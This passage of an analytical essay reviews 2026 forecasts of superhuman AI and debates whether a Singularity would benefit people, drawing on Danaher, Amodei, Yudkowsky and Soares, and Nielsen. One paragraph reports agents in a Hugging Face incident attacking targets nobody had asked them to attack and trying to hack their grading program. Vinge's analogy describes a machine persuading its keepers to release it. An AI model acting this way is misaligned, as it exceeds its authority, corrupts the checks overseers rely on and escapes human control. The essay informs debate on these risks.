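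The group's forecasts first moved later, then earlier. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In January, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* reported that the "doom timeline" had slipped, with superintelligence now expected in 2034. But by April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly.

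The large change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Eli Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The group's members give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028.

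They reached these forecasts partly by extending several trends.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research that AI automates follows its trend | Late 2027 |
| Each ECI point speeds up research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
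| The group's own model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimates | February 2027 |

Most of the methods rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. If that evidence is misleading, the forecasts will be wrong together. The first three methods also assume that further automation will not speed up progress, so they would underestimate its pace if the feedback loop gets stronger.

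The earliest date is also the least convincing. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which is the most aggressive. Because the result was so unlikely under the model, either the measurement or the model may be wrong. The February date comes from keeping only the few simulated histories that match the measurement, which assumes that the measurement and the model are both right. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model but reached no firm conclusion about where it had gone wrong.

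METR thought Anthropic's progress might be only 1.3 times as fast as before. If so, and if AI still caused 80 per cent of the speed-up, AI's contribution would be 24 per cent of the old rate of progress instead of about 70 per cent.

### Christiano's new estimates

Christiano helped invent the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, later worked on AI safety for the US government, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the 2023 interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel described Christiano's timelines for advanced AI as "relatively modest", with a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and a 40 per cent chance by 2040.

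Christiano is now much more alarmed. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he gives about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues without slowing. He means systems much better than people at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he changed his mind because of how well AI was doing in mathematics and computer science research, and because of reports from METR and Anthropic. Christiano also said that his most obvious past mistake was to expect slower progress.

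In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano discusses a related probability, that AI systems will take control from people within three years. He calls the risk high but says any number is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model to rely on and no set of similar past events to count. His one-third probability for superintelligence is presumably subjective too, but an expert's opinion can still be useful, especially when it has changed so much.

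### Forecasters who expect it later

Ege Erdil, whose research on chess programs and economic growth supplied some of the evidence about diminishing returns, now works at Google DeepMind. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that software improvements would set off an explosion within three years. He means a feedback loop that runs on a roughly fixed supply of chips and might produce ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to justify more confidence. His median date for full automation is 2040. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion above 50 per cent.

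Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, also thinks some people overreacted to METR's assessment. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. The assessment changed his mind only slightly because he already believed what AI companies were reporting about their own progress. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

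Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that AGI has a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He says he does not know how fast recursive self-improvement would go, and suspects that nobody else does either. He thinks it might "fizzle out completely" for lack of computing power.

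Other sceptics have given reasons but no probabilities to compare with Christiano's. Ramez Naam thinks the loop is several times too weak, and Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think ideas in AI are getting harder to find. Gary Marcus does not expect a Singularity this decade.

### Which forecasts can be compared?

The table shows the main forecasts from 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
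| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AGI, as most of the panel judges it | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1/3 within a year, without a slowdown |
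| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion, with AI better than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |

A superhuman AI researcher would complete the loop of AI improving AI, but the loop might then be too weak to sustain an intelligence explosion. Someone who sees a 60 per cent chance of such a researcher in 2027, and a 50 per cent chance that an explosion would follow, should put the chance of both at 30 per cent. Lifland and colleagues think rapid acceleration would probably follow. Erdil would accept a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher more readily than a forecast of an intelligence explosion.

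The conditions attached to a forecast can change it just as much. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 50 per cent chance by a certain date if nobody slows down, but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that governments or companies will slow down enough to prevent it. Their overall forecast is 35 per cent. Much of the difference between two headline figures may therefore come from how they treat the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

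Christiano's forecast and the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 per cent can be compared fairly directly. They describe similar systems, neither allows for a slowdown, and their deadlines are about six weeks apart. If the chance is spread evenly over time, Christiano's one-third chance over a year becomes about 37 per cent by the end of 2027, near the bottom of the group's range. The panel's forecast is less directly comparable because its members answered six months before METR published its assessment, and because a system counts as AGI only once it satisfies most of them, which may happen well after somebody builds it.

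Kokotajlo and Erdil are the best forecasters to compare because they discussed the same event and deadline on the same day. They disagree mainly about how far software could improve with a fixed supply of chips. To raise Erdil's estimate from 20 per cent (odds of one to four) to 50 per cent (even odds), evidence would have to be four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if it is not. METR's assessment led Lifland to move his median by about three years, but it did not raise Erdil's estimate to 50 per cent.

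## Would a Singularity be good for people?

Even if an intelligence explosion happens, it could leave people better or worse off. Optimists usually argue that technology has improved human life enormously, so more technology should improve it further. Their evidence is good, but it comes from a period when people directed the machines and employers needed workers.

### What an optimist has to show

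In *Techno-optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher defined techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad. He pointed out that this definition covers many different claims, some much harder to defend than others.

An optimist first has to say which goods they mean. A longer life and a freer society are both good, but a machine might bring one without the other. They also have to say whose good counts. Modern farming has made meat cheap for people, who now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many of them reared in cages or crowded sheds. They then have to say how likely the good outcome is, since an AI able to cure cancer could still be more likely to do something terrible. Finally, they have to say whether technology will bring the benefits more or less by itself, or only if people work for them.

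Danaher considered several objections, including that people soon get used to each improvement and that technology alone cannot solve social problems. He concluded that strong optimism, which treats a good outcome as almost certain, is indefensible. But he thought a modest version might be defensible, because people can solve problems together and build institutions that direct technology towards good ends. Believing this may help make it true, since people who are sure they will fail have little reason to try.

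Danaher's optimism depends on people remaining able to decide what happens. Few people doubted that they could do so with earlier technologies such as the steam engine and the vaccine.

### The record so far

Around 1800, about 43 per cent of children died before they were five, according to Our World in Data. The figure is now just under 4 per cent. The Maddison Project estimates that average income rose about 14-fold between 1820 and 2018, from roughly $1,100 to $15,200 a year in 2011 dollars. The early figures are rough, but the changes are far too large to be measurement errors.

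Technology was essential to these gains, but it rarely produced them alone. Edward Jenner introduced a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case was in 1977, after the World Health Organization had organised a global campaign. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the increase in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Much of the rest came from medicines, insecticides and public health programmes that even poor countries could use. It is encouraging that people can benefit from a technology before they are rich. But people had to run these programmes, which supports Danaher's point about effort.

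Averages can also hide how long people wait to benefit. The historian Robert Allen calculated that British output per worker rose 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 per cent. Wages later caught up, but many of the first factory workers had died by then.

### What optimists expect from AI

Ray Kurzweil expects AI to help medicine reach "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s. After that, each year of research would add at least a year to the life expectancy of people with access to the latest treatments. He expects people to merge with machines, so he is not worried that machines will replace people.

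In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued more broadly that intelligence drives progress, so more intelligence will bring more progress. He also wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, which he called "a form of murder". To show that the benefits would spread, he cited an estimate by William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations and everybody else gets the rest, mostly through lower prices. But Nordhaus studied American business in the second half of the twentieth century, when competitors could usually copy a good idea. His estimate would be a poor guide if one company alone owned a machine that could do almost any job.

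Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) predicts extraordinary discoveries but a recognisable daily life, in which people still love their families and swim in lakes. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, and expects the world to get rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could not afford before. His case for a gentle Singularity depends on two steps. Companies must first solve the problem of *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people want. Then they must make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country has too much of it.

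Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He predicted a roughly tenfold acceleration rather than a hundredfold one because experiments and clinical trials are slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still thought that AI could cure most major diseases within the next five to ten years. He was less hopeful about politics in the 2024 essay, where he saw no strong reason to think that AI would naturally favour democracy and peace in the way he thought it would favour health.

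Amodei is optimistic about what AI could do but much less sure how people will use it. Semafor reported that by January 2026 he was warning that AI might seize power, that autocratic governments might use it for repression, and that individuals might use it to make biological weapons. He also criticised "doomerism". SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that it was "deeply unclear" whether human institutions were mature enough for so much power.

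### Would the gains still reach everyone?

In the past, most people shared in economic growth partly because employers needed their labour. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. For much of the nineteenth century, new technology increased the demand for horses, because railways moved more goods, which horses had to cart to and from stations. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, but only about 3 million by 1960, after engines became better at almost everything horses did. The earlier growth in demand for horses was a poor guide to their future, even though technology kept improving.

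Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who study the economics of technology, replied that people, unlike horses, can vote and own machines. Workers replaced by AI could still live well if they owned shares in AI companies, or if their government taxed those companies and distributed the money. This is a good answer, but it relies on politics to provide the income that used to come from the labour market. People would have to keep their political power without having economic power, and they could not threaten to strike.

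### Can people control a machine cleverer than themselves?

If Vinge was right that an ultraintelligent machine would no longer be a tool, earlier inventions are a poor guide to it. He gave two reasons to doubt that people could keep one under control. The first was that it would escape from any confinement that still let people use it. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. He argued that within several such years the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would lead the masters to open the door.

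He also doubted that engineers could solve the problem by building rules into the machine. Rules strict enough to work would make it less capable, so people competing with one another would prefer machines without them. He thought extinction was possible and might not be the worst outcome, since machines might treat people as people treat animals. But he thought people could still influence how the process began. He recommended more work on helping people and computers think together, which he thought was an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building it from nothing.

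Vinge's prisoner wants to escape because people dislike being locked up, but a machine might not. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make an argument that does not depend on that dislike. They think that AI companies are likely to build machines far more intelligent than people, but that current methods give developers very little control over what these machines will try to achieve. Most of the goals such a machine could pursue would leave no room for people.

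They do not generally distrust technology. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, an online supplement to the book, they describe themselves as much more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and new drugs. They also worry less than most people about nuclear war and the worst effects of climate change. They make an exception for AI because other technologies do not think for themselves, plan to escape or build more powerful technologies. They believe people could learn to build superintelligence safely, given much more time.

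Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their argument with a hypothetical prediction that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Somebody could invent hundreds of stories in which this happens, but it would still be very unlikely because so many other outcomes are possible. They think hopeful stories about superintelligence are similarly specific.

However, they acknowledge that a narrow outcome can be likely if the dominant forces in the world are trying to bring it about. AI companies, for example, put a lot of work into making their models helpful and harmless. The likelihood of a good outcome therefore depends on how well that training works, and whether it would keep working on a machine cleverer than its trainers. Counting the goals a machine could have doesn't settle either question, just as comparing the size of a target with the size of the field doesn't measure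 an archer's accuracy.

### Is AI just a product?

The usual reply to Vinge and Yudkowsky is that AI remains a product, and people design it, test it and decide whether to sell it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can see what happens inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and writes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

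Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says Amodei has to believe that competent management and moderate caution are enough, since nothing else could justify his company's strategy. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he doubts that this would continue with superintelligence.

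The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 offers evidence for both optimists and pessimists. OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei adds that some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and that the agents tried to hack into the program grading their performance. Marcus noted that OpenAI had run the test without its usual safeguards, so it is reasonable to blame the company, as one would for any faulty product. But unlike an ordinary faulty product, the agents looked for weaknesses in their own test. Engineers could contain them because they were not yet very capable, and further progress would make such agents more capable and therefore harder to contain.

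The same problem limits Danaher's defence of optimism. People can work together to correct their mistakes with AI only while they still control it, so they would have to do most of this work before an intelligence explosion.

### Cheaper destruction

Even perfectly obedient machines could be dangerous, because people do not all want the same things. John von Neumann, whose conversation with Ulam gave the Singularity its name, worried about this in his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* He thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely connected for anyone to develop only the useful ones. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and recommended patience, flexibility and intelligence.

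Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that technology was becoming more dangerous. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, which governments can watch. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would eventually require little more than knowledge, and that their products could copy themselves. Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. He had started worrying after discussing Kurzweil's forecast with him in 1998, though Kurzweil himself was hopeful about it.

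In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have known in advance that making one would be so much harder.

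The number of people who can cause a disaster matters a great deal. If N people are able to do it, and each has a chance p of doing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each person with the means to devastate civilisation has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. If a thousand people have the means, the risk is 0.1 per cent a year. If a million do, it is 63 per cent. A society could therefore become much more dangerous without anyone becoming more violent. Bostrom considered near-total surveillance as a way to prevent this. Such surveillance might save civilisation, but many people would not want to live under it.

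The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap instructions that would let an individual or small group cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably discover one if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. He notes that a religious cult, Aum Shinrikyo, tried in the 1980s and 1990s to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everyone. Its members would probably find that easier now.

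Nielsen therefore sees the central problem as how much power AI provides, more than whether it obeys. A dictator or a cult could use an obedient superintelligence to do enormous harm. He is also wary of Vinge's preferred solution, better links between brains and computers. These might help people against a rogue machine, but they could also give dangerous people new abilities.

Nielsen admits it is hard to argue for such risks in the normal way. If people can already describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it does not take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning might also lead people to prevent the disaster, and anyone who knows a workable method has good reason not to publish it. These points explain why there are few detailed scenarios, whether or not the danger is real. Nielsen thinks people's professions influence their opinions on this. In his experience, physicists and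 chemists have a sense of how much power lies hidden in nature, which many economists lack.

### Do defences improve as quickly?

Technology can also protect people. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people should speed up the development of inventions that favour defence over attack. His examples include vaccines, air filters, secure software and better ways to check what is true online. He thinks a society can more easily stay both safe and free when attack is difficult, and gives Switzerland's mountains as a historical example.

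Nielsen's essay gives some support to this idea. Whether a discovery is a recipe for ruin depends on what else people have already invented. For example, a virus that would kill millions in one population may be harmless in another that is immune. So the order of inventions matters as well as their number. But there may also be recipes that no defence works against, and the only protection from those would be never to discover them.

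Defences often take longer to put in place than attacks. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise any Covid vaccine in the United States until December. Designing the vaccine faster with AI would have saved less than two days, because most of the delay came from testing and manufacturing. Someone releasing a dangerous virus would not need to run clinical trials. Defenders have better prospects in software, where a company can use AI to find flaws in a program before selling it and can send one fix to every customer.

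Buterin does not think better defences are enough to make superintelligence safe, and he makes an exception for it much as Yudkowsky and Soares do. Amodei hopes AI will be one of the best defences against careless or malicious uses of AI. This is plausible, provided the defenders can trust their systems and those systems are at least as good as the attackers'.

### Would it help to go more slowly?

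How fast AI should improve is a separate question from whether it is good. In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of their models, though he was as enthusiastic as ever about the benefits. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

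He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. In his view, even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan began with independent evaluators working inside AI companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The last step may be the hardest. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it cannot overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China might reasonably object to slowing down to preserve an American lead.

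In November he proposed laws that might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that critics thought the proposals too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk suggested research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That might reduce misuse, but it would not slow recursive self-improvement, which takes place inside the companies.

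The economics writer Noah Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion in November that slowing AI progress would only delay an explosion. If AI would otherwise reach the critical threshold in 2028, halving the rate of progress might postpone that to 2030. Alignment research would then fall behind, because the machines would improve much faster than people could study them. Smith thinks people could agree to slow AI if they became frightened enough, but not to stop it.

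He also doubts that an explosion is the right worry. Nobody counts AI's rapid progress in mathematics since 2023 as an explosion, but a few more years at the same rate would make AI superhuman in most fields. The economic effects could be sudden even without an explosion, because companies often adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough to buy. So far the effects have been modest. In another article on Noahpinion, Smith observes that most people still go to work, look at screens and collect their pay much as before.

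Smith is probably right that steady progress could lead to much the same machines, but the speed still affects how well people can prepare for them. If defenders need a year to deal with the dangers of each new model, they will be one model behind if models arrive yearly and 12 behind if they arrive monthly. Amodei's waiting period could also do more than Smith suggests. If governments enforced a 90-day wait, it would limit self-improvement to about four rounds a year, however fast the machines worked. By Ord's reasoning about generation times, growth could not then become infinite at any date, although each round might still bring a large improvement.

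Slowing down AI would delay the cures it could bring. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.36 per cent of everybody alive. If only people alive now count, and every life counts equally, the delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by more than 0.36 percentage points to be worth it. If future generations count too, a smaller reduction would be enough. But a delay could also increase the risk of extinction if the careful companies slowed down and a careless one overtook them.
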